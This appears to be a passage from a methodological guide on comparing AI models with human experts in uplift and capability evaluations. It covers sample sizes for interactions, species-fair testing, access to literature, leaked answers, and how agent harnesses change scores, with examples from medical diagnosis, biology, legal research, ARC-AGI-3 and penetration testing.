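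### How many participants an interaction needs

It usually takes far more people to find out whether the paper changes the uplift than to measure the average uplift. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains why. Suppose N people are divided equally among the four groups, and scores within each group have standard deviation σ. The average uplift compares N/2 assisted people with N/2 control participants, so its standard error is

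√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the difference between two uplifts, and it therefore combines four averages, each from only N/4 people. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average uplift. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, detecting an interaction as large as the average uplift takes about four times as many people as detecting the uplift itself. An interaction half as large, which Gelman regards as a reasonable default assumption, takes 16 times as many. In that case, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average uplift would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and statistically significant estimates of it would on average be more than three times too large.

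The paper example is unusually favourable, because its interaction of 0.21 is larger than its average uplift of 0.145. If σ is 0.25, about 93 people are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the average uplift at the usual 5% significance level. The interaction needs about 178, or 1.9 times as many. But if the paper reduced the uplift only from 0.25 to 0.15, detecting the average uplift would take 49 people and detecting the interaction would take 784.

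With the same σ, a study with 110 participants (the median in Paskov and colleagues' interviews) would reliably detect only interactions of about 0.27 or more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which would increase the required sample sizes by about 70%.

Researchers often think of the interaction only after a two-group study gives a surprising result. Data Colada calculates that if the first study had 100 people and the second factor cuts the effect by 70%, the follow-up needs 800 people. It also warns against inferring an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and another isn't. A significant uplift of 0.25 and a non-significant uplift of 0.04 do not establish that the paper made a difference, so the researcher has to test the difference of 0.21 directly.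 If she cannot recruit enough people, she can still report the estimate with its confidence interval, without drawing a firm conclusion from it.

### Three defensible targets

The formula for comparing a model with people works with any common condition, so it can't be used to choose that condition or to decide whether the model and the people should share one. There are three defensible targets.

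| Target | What each side gets | A question it answers in the tax study |
|---|---|---|
| Equal conditions | The same sources, tools, time and attempts | Can the chatbot apply tax law as well as an accountant? |
| Each side at its best | Whatever most improves its own score | Could the best available chatbot set-up replace the best accountants? |
| Conditions of real use | Whatever it would have outside the study | Would ordinary filers do better with the chatbot than with the tools they use now? |

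Only equal conditions remove both gains from the formula. For the other two targets, the gains are part of what the researcher wants to measure. If accountants really have a paid library and chatbot users don't, a comparison of real use should include the library's contribution. All three targets still require scoring everyone with the same rubric.

**Species-fair comparison.** Testing humans and machines under identical conditions can be unfair. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) uses a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does when tested. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer than at a supported one, as if surprised. Their poor motor control limits their performance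 with toys and so hides their competence.

Firestone argues that researchers should make similar allowances when they compare people with machines, and calls this "species-fair" comparison. He recommends three kinds of adjustment, with examples mostly from the image-recognition systems of the time:

- *Limit machines like humans.* Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, could make a system misidentify it. When researchers made the systems view pictures through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly made the same mistakes.
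- *Limit humans like machines.* Some systems identified meaningless patterns as familiar objects, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
- *Give each a suitable version of the task.* Equal treatment is sometimes impossible or undesirable. Psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards give rodents water, children stickers and adults money.

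Firestone argues that allowances of this kind can also confirm a difference, in answer to the objection that they could excuse any failure. Chimpanzees cannot produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words but not the grammar. Because the researchers had removed a likely obstacle, his failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been.

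Millière and Rathkopf apply the argument to language models. They complain that researchers readily infer from a model's failure that it lacks an ability, but do not infer from its success that it has one. They compare asking a model to answer without writing out its reasoning to asking a student to do a maths problem without pen and paper.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word *anthropofabulation* for the habit of measuring animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. In some studies, children took tests on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. Researchers who take human ability for granted can overlook how much sitting with a caregiver helps the children.

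An earlier draft, Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, applies the same criticism to the claim that people learn from far fewer examples than machines. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the brain later replays the experience, so Buckner reckons the session could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples rather than one.

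An uplift evaluation may use an inflated standard of human performance, such as a perfect score on the rubric, which no real expert would achieve, or the results of a few outstanding specialists answering questions in their own fields. A model that scores 0.70 looks mediocre beside a perfect score but impressive if practising experts average 0.40. Inflating the standard makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. A baseline of tired or badly paid experts has the opposite effect. Measuring a clearly defined group of people under recorded conditions addresses both problems.

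Buckner also has a reservation about basing fair comparisons on competence, because people can define a competence in different ways. A disagreement about what matters can then look like a disagreement about the evidence. He lists several reasons for comparing minds with machines, including understanding human thought and replacing human labour. A test that is fair for one purpose may be a poor test for another.

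Firestone mainly asks whether machines process information as people do, a question he separates from the engineering goal of building capable machines. A government assessing the risk of a new model instead needs to know what people will manage to do with it. If novices get poor answers because they ask poor questions, their failure is part of the result, however capable the model is. Zhang and colleagues let participants work with several models over many hours because real users could do so. They argue that testing a model with single questions could overestimate or underestimate what people can achieve with it.

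This reply is convincing for uplift, but testing under realistic conditions requires guessing who will use the model and how. That guess can also go out of date when a better model or tool appears. Assessing severe risks therefore requires testing the model at its best as well as in realistic use. A determined, well-funded user may come close to the model's best performance anyway.

The right test conditions depend on how the results will be used. Equal conditions, with Firestone's adjustments where needed, suit scientific claims about ability and attempts to find out why a model falls short. For decisions about whether to release a product with its existing safeguards, buy it, or change policy in response to it, conditions that match real use are more suitable.

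Comparing the model and the experts at their best is a suitable way to test claims that a model can surpass or replace experts. If only the model is tested at its best and it still loses, it is probably worse than the experts on that task. A company can use such a result to help argue that a model has not reached a danger threshold. If the model wins, however, its advantages may explain the result, and the experts need equally favourable conditions before anyone can claim that the model is better.

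Reporting only the top scorers' results is a poor substitute for testing people at their best. Zhang and colleagues plot the average of the top 50% alongside the overall average, which shows the spread of results. But some people reach the top half through luck, so the top half's average tends to be higher than what the same people would score on a second test.

### Correcting a comparison afterwards

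When researchers discover an asymmetry after collecting the data, they can sometimes repair the comparison without starting again.

**Rerunning the model** under the human condition is often the easiest option. This sets c equal to h in the formula, so the term for what people gain from their own condition becomes zero and only M(h) is left to measure. Unlike a person, a model can attempt the same task afresh, provided its harness clears any stored memory. In the tax study, the researcher would give the chatbot the paid library and one attempt, and with the invented scores she would find the gap of −4. She should also repeat the original runs. If the chatbot no longer scores about 14 with ten attempts, the company may have changed the model, and the new results are not comparable with the old ones.

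Re-grading works when the original answers are still available and only the marking differed. It would correct for the mismatched rubrics on the virology task, but not for the difference in instructions. The same graders should mark human and model answers in a random order without knowing which are which. They should also re-mark some answers whose original marks were sound, to check that their standards haven't shifted.

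**Bounds** are useful when nobody can recover the missing scores. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of questions and averages 0.70 on the rest.

| Treatment of refusals | Chatbot's score |
|---|---|
| Count every refusal as wrong | 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 |
| Exclude refused questions | 0.70 |
| Count every refusal as right | 0.56 + 0.20 = 0.76 |

If accountants average 0.80 on all the questions, they outscore the chatbot whatever the researcher assumes about the refusals. If they average 0.60, the winner depends on the assumption, and the researcher should say so. Even excluding the refused questions assumes that the chatbot would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it refuses mainly the hardest questions, the resulting 0.70 is too high. A researcher who excludes the refused questions should also leave them out of the accountants' average.

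**Excluding affected items** can help when answers leak. Suppose participants average 0.50 on 40 questions and a model averages 0.45, but participants could find 8 of the questions online. If participants averaged 0.90 on those 8, they averaged only 0.40 on the other 32. If the model averaged 0.45 on both sets, it trails by 0.05 on the full test but leads by 0.05 on the unaffected questions. The researcher should exclude the same items for every group, choose them by a rule that ignores the scores, and report the results with and without them. Stopping data collection early, as Zhang and colleagues did on one benchmark, limits the number of affected answers but doesn't remove those already collected.

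Excluding *people* is riskier because the control group may no longer be comparable with the assisted group. If the researcher removes control participants who secretly used a model, those who remain may be more patient, more honest or better at the task than the average recruit.

The hardest mistake to repair is treating the two human groups differently. If only the assisted participants received the paper, statistical adjustment can't separate its effect from the model's, because everyone who had one also had the other. The researcher can't retest those participants without the paper either, because they have already read it. She could use outside evidence to bound the paper's effect, but in the invented experiment that effect was 0.05 with the model and 0.26 without it, so an estimate from people without the model would be too high. If she can't find suitable evidence, she has to recruit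 new participants.

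## Matching access to literature

A group's literature is everything it can read during a task, such as supplied documents, search results, textbooks and paywalled journals, plus everything it already knows. Researchers can control what a group reads by handing out documents and blocking websites, but they can't remove what people remember or what a model learned in training. This prior knowledge differs far more between a model and people than between two randomly assigned groups of people.

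### Why a closed book affects people and models differently

Suppose the tax researcher bans all sources, so the accountants and the chatbot must complete the return from memory. The accountants lose the tax code, official guidance and forum threads they would normally look up. The chatbot was probably trained on much of that text and can still reproduce some of it, though not always accurately. A closed-book test is a reasonable way to measure what each can do unaided, but it is a poor guide to how they would compare at work.

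People can perform much worse when they can't consult the literature. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), from Google Research and Google DeepMind, tested 20 clinicians on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case, listed possible diagnoses without help, and were then randomly assigned to use either search engines and standard medical resources, or those resources plus a language model. The clinicians' top ten included the right diagnosis in 33.6% of cases without help, 44.4% with search, and 51.7% with search and the model. The model alone reached 59.1%. Its lead over the clinicians was therefore 25.5 percentage points when they worked from memory, but 14.7 when they could look things up.

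The measured uplift also depends on whether the control group can search the literature. Clinicians with the model scored 15.6 points above clinicians' unaided lists (36.1% in that comparison), but only 7.3 points above clinicians with search. Clinicians can normally search, so 7.3 points is the relevant uplift. A control group without search would have about doubled the measured uplift.

Models also score lower without search, and how much lower depends on the questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested an agent that searches the web over many steps. When they switched its search off, its score fell from 91% to 89% on MedQA, a set of medical-exam questions, but from 41% to 28% on the harder MedXpertQA.

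### Physicians barred from looking things up

The best-known recent closed-book comparison is Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 NEJM cases into interactive exercises. A physician or a model starts with a short summary, requests details and test results from a separate model that has the case file, and then commits to one diagnosis. The researchers recruited 21 generalist physicians from the US and the UK and told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The models' basic prompt let them ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, but did not mention search.

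The physicians averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% on all 304 cases, and Microsoft's system, in which a model plays a panel of five doctors, reached 85.5% in its most accurate setting. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set, so the difference in cases doesn't explain their lead.

Nori and colleagues give three reasons for the ban: participants could have found the published cases online, some search engines show AI-generated summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the physicians' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities". The first reason is the strongest, although they also note that the cases are behind a paywall. They acknowledge that real physicians use search engines, textbooks, colleagues and guidelines, and they call their human scores a first-order approximation. However, the abstract reports accuracy "four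 times higher" than the physicians' without mentioning the ban.

If search had helped these physicians as much as it helped Google's clinicians, they would have scored about 31%, and the ratio would have been roughly two and a half. This estimate is rough because Google's clinicians saw whole case reports and could list ten diagnoses. Still, the ban is unlikely to account for most of a gap of nearly 60 points. A narrower ban could have blocked the journal and known copies of its cases while leaving textbooks and guidelines open. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents build other agents, took this approach. It barred human participants from the benchmark's own repository but allowed them even an AI coding assistant.

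The models may also have seen the answers to published cases in training. To check, Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases hidden while they developed their system. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the 248 older ones. Memorised answers therefore probably don't explain the result. But with 56 cases, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the check could miss a smaller effect. It also doesn't account for general medical knowledge, which the models still had from training and which the physicians couldn't look up.

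### Questions built on recent papers

If a question depends on a finding published after a model's training data ended, neither the model nor the person can already know the answer from that paper, so both have to find it. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, used recent papers for LitQA2, the literature questions in its LAB-Bench biology benchmark. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe how FutureHouse's experts wrote 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in papers up to 36 months old. The answer had to be in the body of the paper, not the abstract, and ideally nowhere else. The team excluded any question that a person or an AI system answered from another source.

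Questions of this kind go out of date. Thirty-six months is long enough that some of the papers may have been in the training data of 2024 models, and later models may have been trained on the rest and on the published questions. Researchers therefore have to compare each question's date with the training cutoff of each model they test. Even when a question is new, a model's general knowledge of the field can help it guess.

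Skarlinski and colleagues compared their search agent, PaperQA2, with nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science. The participants had about a week for each set of questions and could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions.

| | People | PaperQA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct answers out of all questions) | 67.7% | 66.0% |
| Precision (correct answers out of questions attempted) | 73.8% | 85.2% |

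For this task, the title's claim of "superhuman" performance is based on precision. PaperQA2 declined to answer 22% of the questions, while the human participants declined about 8%, judging by their figures. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from PaperQA2's. The abstract describes the tasks as "without any restrictions on humans", but the researchers asked participants not to use AI tools and could not enforce this.

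PaperQA2 and the human participants also had different access to papers. PaperQA2 skipped any relevant paper whose full text it couldn't get, while a participant with a university login could have read many of those papers. This favoured the participants on questions with paywalled sources, and some of PaperQA2's unanswered questions may reflect missing subscriptions rather than poor searching. A researcher could separate these two causes by recording whether each side could open the source paper, then reporting results for the questions where both could.

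*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, has 168 literature questions that require a written answer instead of a choice from a list. Some are reworded from LitQA2, so their source papers are now at least two years old. *LABBench2* also has questions about figures and tables in three versions: the model gets the image, gets the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. Scores fell from the first version to the second and again to the third. Comparing the versions separates the ability to read a figure from the ability to find it, and researchers could give people the same three versions.

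Other evaluations still use the older benchmark, but not always under the conditions its human participants had. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested models on LitQA2 both without sources and with a search tool containing every paper needed to answer the questions. Access to the tool "dramatically lifts performance", and LitQA2 was the only evaluation on which models did not fall below the human experts. But the people in Skarlinski and colleagues' study had to find each paper among all published literature, while the models searched a prepared collection and faced no paywalls. The result shows that the models can find and use a passage in a small, complete library, but it is weak evidence that they search the literature as well as experts do.

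*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) has a different mismatch, since it compares human scores on the full LAB-Bench with its own system's scores on the public subset, about 80% of the questions. If people scored 10 points higher on the public questions than on the rest, their score on the public subset would be 2 points above their overall score. That difference could change whether people or the system scored higher if their scores were close, but it would matter little if the gap were large.

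### Experts with everything except AI

A third approach lets people use their normal sources and bans only AI. Experts followed this rule, and worked without colleagues' help, when they took the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in April 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems and exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

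The experts' defeat is more striking because they could consult the literature, at least where the model had no search of its own. Zhang and colleagues ran models on the test without search, as far as their paper reports. Letting experts consult the literature also suits the purpose of an uplift evaluation, since it shows whether a model knows more than a specialist can find by ordinary means. However, people with equal access don't necessarily make equal use of it, as novices in the control group had the same web access as the experts but scored far lower.

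Access to literature includes access to its images. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that 172 of the test's 279 questions require images. It tests its model only on the other 107 and correctly compares the result with the experts' score on those same questions, 21.1%.

Both lawyers and AI products could search in Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, published in October 2025. Lawyers from a US firm answered 200 questions about American law, with the same instructions as four AI products. The lawyers could use any research resource except those based on generative AI, because Vals AI wanted to measure the work of an average lawyer "unaided by generative AI". The lawyers scored 69% and the products between 74% and 78%.

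The participants searched different collections. ChatGPT used the open web, the three specialist products often search only their own databases, and the lawyers had whatever their firm provided. On the questions they answered, ChatGPT and the specialist products were equally accurate, at 80%. The specialist products scored 6 points higher on "authoritativeness", the quality of their cited sources. This measure made up 40% of the total, so it added about 2.4 points to their overall score. ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information.

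This is a fair comparison of real use, with two limits. The questions told everyone which jurisdiction to search, which removed part of the research, as Vals AI acknowledges. The market leaders were also absent, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out, so the study can't show how AI performs with the most widely used legal databases.

### Leaked answers

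A leak occurs when a person or model being tested gets the answer instead of working it out. It can happen before the test, if a model's training data included the question and answer, or during the test, if a person or model finds them online. Questions newer than the training data guard against the first kind of leak but not the second.

Wang and colleagues measured the second kind with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches they could inspect in full. They distinguish three levels of leak: the agent may find web addresses that point to the benchmark, a page that contains the question or its source passage, or a page with both the question and its answer. The last column below counts only the third level.

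| Benchmark | Questions | Score without search | Score with search | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical) | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 |

The paper's headline claim is that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, based on Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where it found no trace of the benchmark (20.8%). But the agent found leaked answers to only three questions, which could add at most 2 points. The researchers attribute the rest of the difference to leaks by assuming that the two sets of questions were equally hard. That assumption is doubtful,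 because on MedMCQA the agent scored *higher* on questions where it found no trace of the benchmark.

MedMCQA may be the more serious case. The agent found leaked answers to almost a quarter of the benchmark's questions, and it scored 97.5% on a group containing most of these. If it scored the same on the rest, and would have scored its no-search average of 72.5% without the leaks, then leaks account for about 6 of the 15 points it gained from search. The paper also claims over 95% accuracy after a leak regardless of difficulty, but accuracy was 73% on the 22 MedXpertQA questions in its main leaked-answer group.

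Leaked answers can bias an uplift study in either direction. Uplift looks smaller when control participants find the answers online, but it may look larger if an assistant that searches the web finds answers for people who would never have looked for the exact question. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. The assisted group in Zhang and colleagues' study also had this tool, although on other benchmarks.

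### Choosing what everyone may read

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same access to external tools. There are three ways to apply this to literature, and each measures something different.

| Access | What it measures | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents for everyone | Understanding and applying sources | Reading speed and prior knowledge |
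| Same search for everyone | Finding sources as well as using them | Subscriptions, search skill and leaked answers |
| No literature for anyone | What each group knows and can work out | The text a model absorbed in training |

Giving people and models the same documents suits questions about comprehension. The researcher should provide the same edition to both, including figures and appendices, in a format the model can read. If only people receive a paper, as on the long virology task, the comparison no longer measures comprehension alone.

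Most uplift evaluations should let the control group, the assisted group and the model in a model-alone run search and open the same sources, because people outside the study can look things up. If accountants in a study have a paid tax library, the researcher can put the relevant articles in a folder for the chatbot, or use only questions that can be answered from free sources. A separate model-alone run without search shows how well the model can answer from its training alone.

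Banning literature for everyone is the easiest rule to state, but its results are the hardest to interpret. A ban makes sense for work that people do from memory in practice, such as responding in the first minutes of an emergency. For other tasks, a designer who is mainly worried about leaks can keep the questions private, write new ones, or give everyone a fixed offline collection of pages that leaves out the benchmark. Wang and colleagues recommend private or newly generated tests and isolated environments for agents.

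### Checking what people and models actually read

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to list the permitted resources, but that list doesn't show which ones the model or the participants opened, so the researcher also needs logs. For a model, she should save every search query, every URL it visited and the text it retrieved. For people, she can record browsing on study laptops and have participants note their sources with each answer.

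Logs often have gaps. For example, Zhang and colleagues' platform didn't record queries to Deep Research, so participants had to upload its reports themselves. The researchers also gave each benchmark a code name, which made its questions harder to look up by name.

Wang and colleagues' checks would work on a participant's browsing history as well as on a model's log:

- compare each address with a list of sites that host the benchmark or exam answers;
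- find the longest passage that a page shares with the question, as a proportion of the question's length;
- have a language model judge whether the page gives the answer, and have people verify a sample of its judgements.

On Medbullets, the third check found 83% of the leaks that human reviewers had identified, with no false alarms. *Agent2World* (2025) used a simpler method for tasks whose solutions are long pieces of code. It looked for any run of ten consecutive words or symbols that appeared in both the retrieved pages and the correct solution, and found none. That method would miss a paraphrase or a leaked one-word answer.

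Before the study starts, the researcher should try to open each key source from a participant's laptop and through the model's search tool, because a subscription that works in her office may not work for either.

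## Matching tools

Tools let a group act or compute, such as by running code, operating specialist software, querying a database from a program, doing sums, viewing images or keeping notes. People can do some of this without being given tools, such as seeing the page and remembering what they tried ten minutes ago. A language model by itself takes in text, and often images, and returns text. It can run a program or recall last week's session only if someone has connected it to software that lets it do so. Leaving a tool out of the set-up therefore tends to disadvantage the model more than people.

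Two groups can also nominally have the same tool, but one can do much more with it. Suppose a task needs ten years of daily temperatures. A participant who looks them up on a website one day at a time needs more than 3,600 searches, while a model that can query the same database from a program may need only one.

### What a harness does

A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, is a good example because the nonprofit that made it, the ARC Prize Foundation, publishes its harness and has also tested people on the games. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and no explanation of the rules or the goal. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

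According to the paper and ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, a turn runs roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model a short prompt, the available actions, the current grid as text and some record of earlier turns.
2. The model reasons and writes a reply.
3. The harness looks for an action in the reply. A click needs two coordinates from 0 to 63. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness asks again.
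4. The game carries out the action and returns a new grid.
5. The harness keeps some of what happened for the next turn and discards the rest.
6. The loop stops when the model wins or has used five times as many actions as a typical person needed.

The model contributes only the second step, and a poor choice in any of the others can lower its score. In July 2026, OpenAI staff investigated why their model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and traced much of the problem to step 5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could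 hold about 42 grids at most, and some levels take around 50 actions.

OpenAI then kept the reasoning between turns and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarises old history instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, the same model scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize found an effect in the same direction when it tested OpenAI's next flagship model.

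### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of scores on the same day. The *Standard* harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are for games that ARC Prize keeps off the internet.

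| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The percentages measure efficiency, not the share of games won. If people typically need *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25%, and one that doesn't finish the level scores zero. Later levels count for more.

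The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results under each harness, at different reasoning settings. The gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low setting. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored higher under the Provider Adapter than at full effort under the Standard harness. Oddly, under the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than at the low setting, and almost as high as at medium. Part of that may be noise, since ARC Prize uses a single run, but noise can't plausibly explain a gap between the harnesses of at least 36 points at all six settings.

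A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a reader can't tell what produced it without knowing the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. The like-for-like gain was therefore about 55 points, while the coverage implied 92.

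### Which score belongs beside people's

ARC Prize tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Most games had about ten players, who each got one attempt. The paper lists 486 participants, and the later data release gives 458. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people got the same prompt and list of actions as the models. They saw the grid on a screen and played with buttons and a keyboard, without a code interpreter or scratch pad.

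They did, however, remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. A model loses most of its reasoning between moves under the Standard harness, so the Provider Adapter is the closer match for a comparison with people. ARC Prize used the Provider Adapter for its own comparison, in which Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The match isn't exact, since a stored record of reasoning may be more complete than what a person can remember without paper. The Standard harness remains the right choice for comparing models from different companies.

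The human side of the comparison needs as much care. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. In the 342 public plays it released, people completed the whole game 145 times, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the efficiency measure. That estimate shouldn't be compared directly with Astra's scores above, because it covers the public games while Astra's scores cover private ones, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The human baseline behind the 96% is the median, for each level, among people who finished that level. Astra therefore beat the typical successful player, which is a higher standard than the typical participant.

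ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote programs to find routes and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize rightly treats this as a different condition from the human one. The scoring increases the difference because it counts only moves in the game as actions. A model with code can try thousands of moves in its own simulation without adding to its action count, while a person without a pencil has to imagine them.

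### Harness effects on other tasks

In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of analysing data from biological tissue, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in the Latch agent. The two better harnesses helped mainly on tasks that required many steps and some programming. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites coding results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34%, and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%, when testers replaced the SWE-agent harness with a generalist one.

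Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) suggests that they do. GPT-4o's scores on a coding benchmark ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across harnesses, while those of the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which the survey groups together, ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But Sonnet 4.5's 34-point drop and the Astra results suggest the opposite. A minimal harness in the survey also came within a point of the best, which suggests that elaborate harnesses aren't necessarily better.

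A researcher also can't look up a harness's usual advantage and add it to a score. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), no harness led consistently, and an advantage measured with one model didn't carry over to another. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific tasks, and again the better harness depended on the model. The size of this interaction between model and harness, of the kind described earlier, also varies by task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent model rankings are across harnesses and found a reliability of 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.15 on another, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

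Some apparent harness effects come from careless setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites one harness that scored 19.1% when testers connected it to a benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% when they connected it properly. Other effects may be chance, because an agent's score can change from one run to the next. Evaluators should therefore repeat runs within each harness before drawing conclusions from a difference between harnesses.

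A fair comparison with people involves trying several harnesses on practice tasks, choosing one before the real test, and reporting its name and version. To measure what a particular product adds, evaluators have to use the harness its users get.

### A security test with identical machines

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) went further than most in giving both sides the same equipment. Penetration testers look for security weaknesses in a system with its owner's permission. Ten professionals and several AI agents (models in harnesses) worked on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines.

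- **Access.** All ten professionals worked within the same defined part of the network and had accounts with a student's permissions.
- **Tools.** People and agents used the same virtual machine, with the same operating system.
- **Hours.** The researchers asked professionals for at least ten hours' work. They ran their own harness, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but counted only the first ten. Other agents declared themselves finished much sooner, in one case within 20 minutes.
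- **Scoring.** Every valid finding earned points for technical complexity plus 1 to 8 points for severity, by the same formula for everyone.

ARTEMIS with a mixture of models came second of 15, ahead of nine professionals. With GPT-5 alone it came seventh, while GPT-5 came eleventh in Codex and last in the CyAgent harness. But on a set of short security exercises, GPT-5 had scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, and the researchers attribute the difference to chance. Comparing harnesses on short exercises can therefore miss an effect that appears over a long job. The ranking is only suggestive, because each agent had one run and the researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small for proper statistical tests.

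Some asymmetries remained. The top-ranked professional had done a lot of preparation before receiving the virtual machine. ARTEMIS could run up to eight copies of a model at once, so it got more than ten hours of work done in ten hours.

Using the identical machine didn't equalize everyone's abilities either. Eight of the ten professionals found one weakness that required using a graphical interface, and ARTEMIS missed it unless the researchers gave it hints. Another weakness was on an old system that modern web browsers wouldn't display. None of the professionals got past that obstacle, but ARTEMIS did, using typed commands.

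### Identical tools or equivalent ones

A researcher could match tools by either of two standards. *Literal identity* means models and humans get the same tools through the same interface. *Functional equivalence* means they can perform the same operations, such as reading a cell's colour, averaging a column or looking back at an earlier step, each through an interface they can use.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* leans towards giving people and AI identical, rather than equivalent, tools and response formats. ARC Prize likewise tries to replicate "the exact same testing procedure" for both. Outsiders can use a list to check whether two set-ups are identical, but whether different set-ups are equivalent depends on the designer's judgement, and a designer who wants a certain result can favour one side.

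Tools can also contain knowledge. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. In a less extreme case, researchers built a harness around a few public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied some of the skill, which helped only on games that suited the harness.

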